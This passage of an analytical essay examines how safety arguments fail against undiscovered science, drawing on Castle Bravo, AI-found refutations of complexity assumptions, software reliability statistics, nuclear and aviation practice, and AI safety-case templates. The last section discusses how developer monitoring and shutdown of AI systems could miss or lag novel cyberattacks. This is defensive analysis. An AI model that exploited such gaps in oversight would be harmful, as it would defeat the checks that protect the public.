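American physicists made a serious error about a similar kind of reaction twelve years later. Castle Bravo was a United States test of a fusion bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The bomb's main fuel was lithium, which comes in two natural forms. The designers at Los Alamos expected lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion and lithium-7 to do nothing, so they removed much of the lithium-7 and ignored the rest.

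But a fast neutron can break lithium-7 into helium and tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, while leaving a neutron free to cause more reactions. Tritium fuses readily with deuterium. The lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6, and the bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, more than any later American test. Ord gives the predicted yield as 5 million tons, and Ord and colleagues give a range of 4 to 8 million. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Weapon designers later used lithium-7 as a main ingredient.

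Ord and colleagues classify this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the relevant theory but left out one reaction. The designers would have had trouble distinguishing it from a failure of the theory. Their list of reactions looked complete, and more careful arithmetic on it would have given the same wrong answer.

Ord uses the 1954 Castle Bravo test to question the wartime ignition check. Castle Bravo's designers had spent longer on their calculation than the wartime physicists and knew more about fusion, yet they were wrong by a factor of three. The ignition argument had a margin of only 1.6 at its weakest point. The comparison is a little unfair, because that point lay at temperatures no planned bomb could reach and the physicists had deliberately exaggerated the reactivity of nitrogen. Castle Bravo is also famous because it went wrong, so we can't use it to estimate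 how often such calculations fail. But Ord wants the chance of a major error to be below 1 per cent before anyone risks the whole world, and given the Castle Bravo error, it is hard to believe that a small group working in secret had met that standard.

### A widely used assumption falls

In October 2026 an assumption failed in computer science, where researchers had carefully recorded which results depended on it. Computer scientists can rarely prove that a problem is hard, so they assume that one problem is hard and prove what follows. Many started from a problem called 3-SAT.

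A 3-SAT problem has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The task is to find whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was the assumption that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. A stronger version, SETH, was that c approaches 1 as the number of variables allowed in each condition grows.

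AI models at two companies refuted ETH, and SETH fell with it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core method on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's model found its own method independently. Lance Fortnow explained that one in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). It takes roughly

2^(K·n·log log n / √log n) steps,

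where K is a constant. The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the method eventually beats 2^(cn) for every fixed c. Both companies produced versions of their proofs that a computer can check. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, described another a month later.

Several well-known results lost their support:

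- Finding k points in a network that are all connected to one another takes about nᵏ steps by the obvious method. ETH implied that no method could do fundamentally better.
- Given n lists of numbers, SETH implied that looking for two that are "orthogonal" (their products sum to zero) takes nearly as long as comparing every pair.
- SETH also implied that nobody could do much better than the standard method for counting the edits that turn one text into another.

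Fortnow points out that these conclusions may still be true. Each theorem has the form "if ETH holds, this problem is hard", which remains correct after ETH is refuted but no longer gives a reason to think the problem is hard. For a safety case built on such a theorem, the refutation would be an undercutting defeater. A proof checker would not have found the error, because it was in the assumption.

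The new method left much else unchanged. It doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, remains open. The method is also useless in practice. For a million variables, even with K set to 1 and base-2 logarithms, the exponent is 0.97n, which is barely better than trying every possibility. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's settings that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the method will never beat the kind of program people already use for such problems.

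The refutation of ETH didn't break deployed encryption. An attacker could write the search for a 128-bit key as a 3-SAT problem, but that problem would have far more than 128 variables, and the new method would still have to try every possibility. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) makes the general point that weakening a hardness assumption doesn't necessarily break a cipher.

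This reassurance doesn't extend to other AI results. At the end of November, Anthropic published a method for attacking lattice problems with a quantum computer. These problems, which involve regular grids of points in many dimensions, underlie new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concludes that some of these problems no longer count as hard for a quantum computer, although the method appears impractical. In *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin (2026) reports no immediate danger to existing systems. But America's National Security Agency has urged an immediate move to quantum-resistant encryption. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) says that separate, unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warning.

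Computer scientists relied on complexity assumptions such as ETH. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like SETH, but that researchers probably wouldn't disprove them in the near future. They lasted another ten years. Because his claim had a time limit, it held up better than a claim of permanent safety would have.

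### Can anyone use the formula?

The weakest point in the method of Ord and colleagues is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. They admit that we have very little idea what value to give it. If the reported risk is one in a billion and the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, the answer depends almost entirely on this guess:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
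|---|---|
| Certain | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

A flawed safety argument can easily have a true conclusion. The supernova argument that the RHIC collider was safe overlooked the fact that only survivors can make observations, but the collider did not destroy the world. If an argument is flawed, a reasonable starting estimate of the risk is the one people would have given before the argument was written, though for a new technology those estimates may differ by a factor of a million.

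The formula is more useful for working out what someone must believe to go ahead. Ord and colleagues apply it to the LHC. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, out of a population of 6.5 billion. The overall risk must then be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw has to be below 0.15 per cent. That may well be true, but it needs a supporting argument, which the LHC's safety report didn't include.

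Another objection, that doubt about an argument could just as well mean the risk is lower than reported, applies to ordinary risks but not to very small ones. If the reported risk is one in a billion, nearly every other possible value is higher.

Critics also worry that the formula could block anything, because nobody can prove with certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, with no plausible way for a pencil to do so, not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel out. This reply works less well for an AI system that does research. Research has produced dangerous discoveries before, and people can't assume that the dangers of doing it and of not doing it are exactly equal. They would have to weigh the two, including the cures and defences they would lose by stopping.

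The formula also applies to the paper that proposes it. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and the reported risk of one in a billion is right, and a 10 per cent chance that the risk is one in a million. The average is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported risk.

### Arguments that fail together

Ord and colleagues argue that even if every argument might be flawed, adding an independent one reduces the doubt. If independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all of them are flawed is 1 in a million for two arguments and 1 in a billion for three.

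The gain depends on the arguments being independent. Suppose that they share an assumption with a chance s of being false, and that each also has its own separate chance r of failing. The chance that all k arguments fail is

s + (1 − s)·rᵏ,

which can never fall below s. Keep each argument's total chance of failure at 1 in 1,000, but let a tenth of it come from the shared assumption, so that s is 1 in 10,000.

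| Number of arguments | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | about 1 in 10,000 |

With two arguments, the shared assumption makes joint failure about 100 times as likely. The third argument barely lowers that probability, and a hundred more would barely lower it further.

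Kelvin's work shows how arguments can look independent when they aren't. Besides using the Earth's heat, he estimated the age of the Sun from the energy it could release by shrinking, and again got tens of millions of years. The agreement must have seemed reassuring, since the calculations concerned different objects and processes, but both left out nuclear energy.

The hardness assumptions of computer science had a similar weakness. Two others fell in the same month as ETH. They concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and APSP, the problem of finding the shortest routes between all points in a network. Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, derives both results from a single new algorithm. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), published notes from two years earlier on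 why he had believed all three assumptions. For each he had written that lots of people had worked on the problem without success. That is evidence about what human researchers can find, and it became weaker for all three problems once AI systems could search as well. (It doesn't follow that every such belief is false. Gasarch notes that a fourth assumption of this kind, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true.)

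A developer can reduce the overlap between arguments by choosing ones that depend on different facts, as the LHC reviewers did when they supplemented an argument from black hole evaporation with one from the survival of old stars. Separate review teams also help catch errors in arithmetic and modelling. But teams working at the same time are all unaware of the same undiscovered science, so hiring more of them does little to reduce s.

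The shared assumption can also appear after engineers have built the layers. Some web browsers protect a connection with both an older encryption method and a lattice-based one, so an attacker must break both. The lattice-based method is there because a large quantum computer would break the older one. If someone made Anthropic's new attack practical, the same computer could break both.

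## How do older safety fields handle hazards nobody has listed?

Doctors, bridge builders and nuclear regulators have always had to approve things without knowing everything that could go wrong. They use statistics to limit the risk from causes nobody has listed, and rules to limit the damage if the statistics are wrong.

### What a clean record is worth

The rule of three turns a clean record into an upper limit on the failure rate, such as the limit of one in a thousand after 3,000 test runs without a failure. As with the cosmic-ray bounds, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is about e^(−pn), where p is the chance of failure in each trial. The chance of such a clean record falls to 5 per cent when pn reaches 3, so at 95 per cent confidence

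p ≤ 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed a new operation 50 times without a death can rule out only a death rate above 6 per cent. The limit covers deaths from every cause, including complications that no textbook describes, so it is a modest example of a bound that doesn't depend on knowing the mechanism.

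The rule of three limits the average number of events in a future series, and chance can push the actual number higher. If the surgeon's true death rate is 6 per cent, an average of three patients will die in the next 50 operations, and more than three will die about a third of the time. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) criticise people who treat three as an upper limit on the actual number.

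*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can lead to bad decisions when people base later choices on them. Suppose a standard operation kills 1 patient in 100, and a slightly gentler version has caused no deaths in 100 patients. The upper limit for the gentler version is 3 per cent. A hospital that treated this as the expected death rate would reject an operation that is probably safer. The paper advises that it is "better to be candid than conservative", which means using everything known about the operation and stating the remaining uncertainty.

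### Estimating the chance of a surprise

The rule of three is for a record with no failures. If there have been many, the record can also indicate how likely the next one is to be of a new kind. Alan Turing worked out the method while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. In a record of N observations, let N₁ be the number that are the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate is

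P(the next observation is of a new kind) ≈ N₁/N.

If a railway has 500 incident reports, and 60 of them describe a kind of incident that appears only once, the estimated chance that the next report will describe a new kind is 60/500, or 12 per cent. This is because a report picked at random from the 500 has a 12 per cent chance of being unlike all the others, and the next report to arrive is in much the same position.

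This estimate doesn't require anyone to describe the missing kinds of incident, so it is a useful check on a claim that a hazard list is complete. A railway with 60 one-off incidents in 500 plainly hasn't finished its list. But the formula gives an estimate, not a bound, and it doesn't predict how severe the new kind of incident will be.

The Good-Turing estimate also depends on how observers classify what they see. Before 1938, physicists had repeatedly seen the same few particles leave nuclei, so the estimate for a new kind of nuclear break-up would have been about zero. Fermi's team had already produced fission but had mistaken its products for new heavy elements.

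### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators want critical systems on airliners to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a failure in software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With one copy running, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.1 million years. With ten copies, about as many as budgets usually allow, it is 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is still 114 years. A good estimate of the failure rate would require more than one failure.

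Engineers can also fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent to under 0.1 per cent over six stages of repair. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The exception was a system that seldom receives an input and can be tested much faster than real time. If it received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 months of testing would be enough.

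Successive repairs improve reliability less and less because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

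Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no other knowledge of a program should conclude after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their analysis, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only a 10 per cent chance of running another 9,000. Establishing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours would first require observing a billion, which would take about 115,000 years. A company's past successes don't help much either. If its methods have produced n products that all met the target, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance of falling short, even if the new project closely resembles the old ones.

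Computers have since become much faster, so engineers can simulate far more hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their argument still holds, because more simulation shifts the doubt to whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They deny having set a fixed numerical limit on the reliability engineers can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, and the one for a newer design no more than once in a billion.

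Industry standards haven't removed this difficulty. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### Confidence that comes from the design

Airliners are extremely reliable, and regulators approve them before they have flown a billion hours. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that engineers first study a system's design and construction until they have good reason to believe it contains few or no faults. They then combine that belief with test results using conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst about everything the belief leaves open.

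Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that if engineers are 95 per cent sure a system has no faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing, it is likely to run for another 10n hours without failing. Someone who knew nothing about the design would put the chance of that at only 1 in 11, or 9 per cent. For the engineers, the chance is at least 96 per cent, assuming that a faulty system would fail at a constant rate, whatever that rate is.

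The engineers had most of this confidence before the test. A system without faults never fails, so they were already 95 per cent sure it would not fail, and n hours of testing added little more than one percentage point to the guaranteed figure. The method therefore works only for people who understand the design very well. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently understand systems based on machine learning well enough to have that confidence in them.

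The method also allows approval in stages. Ten thousand hours of testing can justify 100,000 hours of service in the first year, and that year's record can justify a larger fleet in the next. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects to staged approval based only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when engineers have good reason to trust the design from the start.

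### How a discovery breaks the sample

All these methods assume that the future will resemble the sample. Bloomfield and Rushby list ordinary reasons why it may not, such as software updates, a changing environment and exposure to attackers. Scientific discoveries can make the future differ from the sample even more.

If a cipher has protected a billion messages without being broken, the rule of three puts the chance of a break at no more than 3 in a billion per message. But if a mathematician then publishes a fast way to break the cipher, every later message is exposed, along with any old ones that an attacker has stored. The safety of every message depended on the same undiscovered fact, so the record is closer to one trial of this risk than to a billion independent ones.

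The Good-Turing estimate and conservative Bayesian inference both rely on what was known before a discovery. A railway's old incident reports can't include the kinds of incident that a new technology will make possible. Engineers who are 95 per cent sure that a design is sound have judged it by the science of their day, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb did when they left lithium-7 out of their yield calculations. A statistical bound can hold only until a discovery changes the conditions of the trials, and nobody can tell from the trials when that will happen.

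### Unknown contributors in nuclear rules

Nuclear regulators plan explicitly for risks missing from their calculations. An American reactor operator uses a probabilistic risk assessment, a model used to estimate how often combinations of breakdowns and human errors would damage the reactor. NUREG-1855, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised in 2017, gives guidance on the uncertainties in these models. It uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for uncertainty from contributors to risk that the model leaves out.

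Operators know about some of the omissions. For example, a plant may have no earthquake model, or may not have analysed accidents that start while the reactor is shut down. The operator can then extend the model or use a bounding analysis to show that the missing part contributes little. Other omissions are unknown, for instance because nobody has recognised a way the plant can fail. According to the NRC guidance, a bounding analysis works only for known sources of uncertainty. For unknown sources, the NRC relies on other methods, including safety margins. It also describes a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action.

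The other main protection is defence in depth, which uses several layers so that no single failure leads to disaster. In a reactor, a metal casing encloses the fuel, a steel vessel encloses the core, and a thick containment building encloses the vessel. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, found that people have not always used or defined the term consistently. But the NRC is clear that the approach is meant to compensate for uncertainty, including uncertainty from lack of experience with new technology.

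The 1979 Three Mile Island accident shows why the regulator relies on layers of protection. A blocked filter, closed valves, a hidden warning light and a faulty indicator combined in a way nobody had planned for, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped. The building only had to withstand the resulting pressure and heat, so its designers didn't need to foresee the sequence of failures that produced them.

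Layers of protection help less if one event can defeat several of them. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut power from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. Engineers knew about tsunamis but had underestimated how high this one could be. An undiscovered phenomenon could also defeat several layers at once.

Some protective measures depend on knowing how a hazard causes harm. The NRC guidance discusses the fire watch, a person who patrols a plant to make up for a faulty fire barrier. A patrol helps if fires grow slowly but does nothing against a powerful electrical arc, so the operator has to know what sort of fire to expect. Safety margins have a similar limitation. An engineer can make a beam twice as strong as it needs to be because weight is a known source of stress, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such quantity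 to which a margin can be applied. A developer guarding against hazards from undiscovered science wouldn't know which quantity needed the margin.

### Unknown scenarios on the road

Carmakers face more ordinary surprises. A self-driving car can have an accident even when every part works as designed, for instance if its camera doesn't recognise a person in an unusual costume. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

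The standard divides driving scenarios by whether people know about them and whether they are dangerous. Engineers deal with known dangerous scenarios by improving the car or restricting where it drives. They look for unknown dangerous ones with simulations, varied tests and long road trials, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The carmaker must also keep watching for new hazards after releasing the car.

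Bloomfield and Rushby describe these experiments as often massive but still incomplete, and self-driving cars show why. Human drivers in the United States have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. By the rule of three, a maker would need 300 million test miles without a fatal accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that its car has no more than 10 per billion miles. Strictly, it would need another 300 million after any software update that might affect safety.

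The American standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case whose claims have measurable indicators. Suppose one claim is that the car's cameras and radar rarely give conflicting readings about whether someone is in the road. If the fleet records more conflicts than the safety case allows, the company has found a defeater for that claim, perhaps before anyone has been hurt, and must investigate.

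How well this works depends on how the surprises are distributed. Suppose a fleet meets one dangerous surprise per million miles, and engineers can always prevent a particular surprise from happening again.

| | Ten common kinds of surprise | Ten thousand rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 10 million miles | Once in 10 billion miles |
| Surprises after 100 million miles | About 100, with each kind seen about ten times | About 100, nearly all different |
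| Good-Turing estimate that the next is new | Near zero | Near 100 per cent |
| Reduction in risk from preventing all those seen | Nearly all of it | About 1 per cent |

A company could tell which situation it was in by counting the events that appear only once in its log. Monitoring after release is therefore important, and developers have proposed it for AI safety cases too. On the road, most surprises involve one car at one moment, so the company can correct the rest of the fleet after a single accident. Monitoring provides less protection when the first surprise can affect every car at once, as a new kind of attack on their shared software could.

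### Containment by degree of ignorance

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Nobody knew whether the results would be dangerous. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume.

In their summary statement, the organisers, Paul Berg and four colleagues, made containment part of the design of every experiment and matched its strength to the estimated risk. They described four levels of risk, from minimal to high. Researchers would use both physical barriers, such as special laboratories, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. They would postpone a few kinds of experiment until better containment was available.

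Biologists were to take precautions even when nobody had identified a hazard. DNA from warm-blooded animals might contain unrecognised viruses, so they were to keep it in weakened bacteria and fairly strict laboratories until they had worked out what each fragment contained. They could then relax the precautions. This was conservative in Szilard's sense, but most biologists could accept it because the rules delayed or complicated far more experiments than they stopped. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience accumulated and no serious harm appeared.

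To justify relaxing the rules, biologists needed knowledge of the organisms themselves as well as a record of experiments without harm. If they had done 10,000 experiments in strict laboratories without harm, the rule of three would have given an upper bound on the risk of further experiments under the same conditions. That record would have shown much less about the risk of doing the experiments in ordinary laboratories.

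Asilomar also had a narrow agenda. The organisers left out deliberate misuse, and their barriers were meant to contain organisms and couldn't stop knowledge from spreading through journals as usual. A developer could apply Asilomar's principle to any laboratory that carries out an AI system's experiments, by keeping an uncharacterised product under strict containment until someone understands it.

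### A margin in the wrong quantity

The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 with one of the longest spans in the world and an unusually thin deck. On 7 November, in a wind of about 42 miles an hour, the deck began to twist, and about an hour later the main span fell into the water. Nobody died, because officials had closed the bridge to traffic.

Its designers had allowed for much stronger winds but had treated wind as a steady push. A thin deck can also twist, which changes the airflow around it in a way that drives more twisting. The margin against a steady push gave almost no protection against this twisting. Aircraft engineers had been studying similar movements in wings since the First World War, and wind had wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century. The collapse was therefore an unnoticed consequence of known science, and a bridge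 designer who had consulted an aircraft engineer might have foreseen it.

There were also warnings, because the deck had risen and fallen in moderate winds since before the bridge opened. A professor at the University of Washington was testing models and had proposed changes to the deck only days before the collapse. Engineers were learning from the small failures, but too slowly to prevent the large one. They later made wind-tunnel tests routine for long bridges, and the replacement that opened in 1950 had a much stiffer deck.

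### Epistemic accidents

On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot section of roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the aircraft. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) examines why the engineers had thought this couldn't happen.

Boeing's engineers had expected metal fatigue and had two defences against it. Cracks were supposed to grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them. If the skin tore, strips of metal around each ten-inch panel were supposed to redirect the tear, so that a small flap would open and release the pressure safely. The design allowed for a crack of up to 40 inches. Boeing had tested this by driving 15-inch blades through a pressurised fuselage, because its engineers believed the largest holes would come from a broken engine blade. It had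 also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number planned for the aircraft's life, without producing a major crack.

The test fuselage was new, well bonded and dry, whereas the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had spent its life in salty air, and had poorly bonded joints that let in water. Corrosion strained the rivets, and tiny cracks formed beside them in a line. These suddenly joined into a single crack longer than 40 inches, which the metal strips could not stop. The inspections and the strips both relied on the same beliefs about how cracks grow, so as layers of defence they were less independent than they had seemed.

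Downer, a sociologist, calls this an epistemic accident, one that happens because a technical belief is false even though engineers had good reasons to hold it. He contrasts it with fellow sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", in which small everyday faults combine by bad luck, as at Three Mile Island. The same combination will probably never recur, and engineers learn little from it, but a false belief endangers every machine built on it. Two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months in 1954, and investigators recovered the wreckage and found the cause only after the second crash.

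Epistemic accidents should be more common in designs that go further beyond past experience. Novelty is therefore a rough warning sign of hazards that developers can't list, although Downer admits that nobody has a good way to measure it.

### What explains aviation's record?

Even the best tests rest on beliefs that may be false. Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that the limits of tests and models should make near-perfect reliability impossible to achieve. He explains why airliners are so safe despite these limits by looking at their history. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, and they were reluctant to replace aluminium with newer materials because they would lose the benefit of decades of knowledge about how aluminium fails. Investigators learned much of the rest from hundreds of crashes that killed thousands of people.

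Downer argues in his later work on aviation and nuclear energy that the calculations regulators use to predict the reliability of new airframes can't work in principle, and that they work in practice for reasons specific to aviation. The nuclear industry therefore can't cite aviation's record as proof that such calculations are reliable. There are far fewer reactors than airliners, and nobody would accept hundreds of reactor accidents in order to learn from them. An AI developer would have even less basis for citing aviation's record, since new models differ so much from old ones.

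Many disaster researchers would resist calling the Aloha accident unavoidable. Barry Turner, a founder of the field, found that people had failed to act on warnings before the disasters he studied. Official investigators blamed the airline's maintenance for the Aloha accident, and a passenger had noticed a crack while boarding but told nobody. Andrew Hopkins criticises Perrow's related theory for fitting few accidents and offering little help in preventing them, and the same criticism applies to the idea of epistemic accidents.

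Downer replies that his argument doesn't depend on Aloha. If well-supported beliefs are sometimes false, and some accidents result from false beliefs, then some accidents will happen even to careful engineers. He accepts that many or most accidents have organisational causes, and that companies could misuse the idea to escape blame. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he described the cause of a Boeing 737 losing a door plug in 2024 as a simple and preventable error.

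His reply shows that epistemic accidents exist, but not how common they are. Aloha probably had both kinds of cause, since better maintenance might have saved that aircraft without correcting the belief about cracks. Because such accidents exist, a safety case can't claim that careful work has removed every hazard, but their existence alone doesn't let us quantify the hazards that remain.

### When the first failure is too large

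Reactor operators, carmakers and aircraft manufacturers all try to limit what a failure can do and to learn from small failures before large ones happen. Both habits work without a complete list of hazards. Suppose a new type of airliner has 20 hidden flaws, and each is discovered through one accident that kills 100 people. The accidents would kill 2,000 people in total, but the fleet would become safer after each one and the industry would survive. Learning from accidents fails if a single flaw could kill most of humanity, because nobody might be left to correct the design.

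Learning from a failure, even a small one, requires that it stop or at least spread more slowly than the response. A gene drive that escaped from a laboratory, for example, might do little damage at first, but it could keep spreading while people worked out what had gone wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that recovering after a failure is not a strategy for existential or irreversible risks. They suggest using the same techniques for early warnings and near misses, so that people can impose controls before a system reaches a critical stage.

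## What do safety cases for AI systems say about novel threats?

The best-developed template for an AI safety case also relies on early warnings. Goemans and colleagues published it in 2024 as an outline a developer could fill in to argue that a model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. They chose cyberattacks because researchers understand the near-term risks fairly well, so this should be one of the easier subjects for a safety case.

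The template divides attacks into two kinds. Conventional attacks use techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed", while novel ones would use speculative AI capabilities and methods nobody knows yet. For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the attacker is someone like a data analyst, with little or no knowledge of security, up to $1,000 to spend and several weeks to work. The target is critical national infrastructure, such as the energy supply. To assess whether the model could raise this person to the level of someone with one to three years of professional experience, testers give the model capture-the-flag exercises, which involve finding text hidden in a practice system.

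For novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues accept that developers may be unable to foresee the relevant risk models. They therefore use other evidence to support the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks:

- The developer monitors the system, its use in other products and the wider threat landscape, with help from governments and specialist firms.
- If monitoring turns up a new risk, a written procedure commits the developer to revising the safety case.
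- An emergency procedure allows the developer to take the system offline quickly.

The two kinds are supposed to cover every possible attack, but the definitions leave a gap. An attack that researchers have described on paper but nobody has carried out isn't "currently observed", and its method isn't unknown either. Burt's gene drive was in this position in 2010. A developer could close the gap by defining "novel" to include every attack that isn't conventional, but the category would then mix attacks the developer could test for today with attacks nobody can foresee.

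### A promise to react

Suppose that all three supports work perfectly. The developer spots each new kind of attack, revises the safety case and shuts the system down. The system has still helped someone carry out at least one novel attack, so the claim of no risk was false. The supports could at most justify a weaker claim, that the developer will react before the harm becomes unacceptable. That claim needs a premise about speed:

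time to detect + time to revise the case + time to shut down < time until the harm is unacceptable.

Goemans and colleagues mention two defeaters here. Harm might spread faster than anyone can notice and respond, especially if the developer has released the model for anyone to download. Developers also have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

Feakins and colleagues object that the claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence establishes it. The omission matters because that argument would have needed the premise about speed.

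*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an argument about novel attacks, with invented details. The imaginary developer takes one day to detect a novel attack, five to revise the safety case and one to take the system offline, seven days in all. The argument therefore depends on a limit to the damage an attack could do in a week. The example bases this limit on the claim that no past novel attack cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection.

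That historical claim excludes losses that occur before an attack is detected. Attackers try to stay hidden, and Barrett and colleagues think it will probably remain doubtful that every attack would be detected within a day. The claim also relies on a record of attacks that people devised without this system's help, and a discovery could make that record as irrelevant as the record of the cipher that had protected a billion messages.

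Shutting down the system may also come too late. If the system has found a new mathematical method for breaking into computers, attackers who have learned the method can still use it after the developer takes the system offline. The shutdown can still prevent the system from making another dangerous discovery.

Barrett and colleagues found a further difficulty in Bloomfield and Rushby's method, which requires a risk assessment for every remaining doubt. To assess the doubt about monitoring, the developer must estimate how likely a novel attack is to go unnoticed and how much damage it would do. These estimates are difficult because nobody can foresee such attacks, which is the only reason the developer is monitoring. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, the ability to withstand an attack whatever form it takes.

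Their checklist of possible defeaters includes an entry for "unknown unknowns", which covers whether the developer has acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable. In the example of a good answer, the developer points out the limits of the evidence and adopts an adaptable monitoring plan. Any developer could satisfy this entry, and the plan would raise the same doubts about monitoring. A more demanding entry covers the habit of considering only risks that come easily to mind. Its example is a team that adds at least one threat nobody in the literature is discussing.

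### When does a discovery open an easier route?

Goemans and colleagues ask developers to test not every risk model, but at least those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. They argue that if the system can't help with these, there is unlikely to be another area of high concern.

This is often sensible, since someone who can't pick a cheap padlock probably can't open a bank vault. Let d(r) be the skill needed to cause harm by route r, and let s be the system's skill. If r₀ is the easiest route and the tests show that

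s < d(r₀),

then s is also below d(r) for every other route. This reasoning requires r₀ to be the easiest of all routes, including those nobody has found. It also treats skill as a single scale.

A discovery breaks the first requirement if it opens a route that is easier than r₀. The route's difficulty depends on how hard the discovery is to use, which may have little to do with how hard it was to make. Finding a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer might take an exceptional mathematician, but a novice could run the finished program. Similarly, laboratories spent over a decade trying to redirect natural DNA-cutting enzymes before Cas9 made the same job routine.

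The easiest known route may not be the easiest even today. Goemans and colleagues note that governments sometimes keep attack methods secret for national security, and recommend working with the authorities to reduce this problem.

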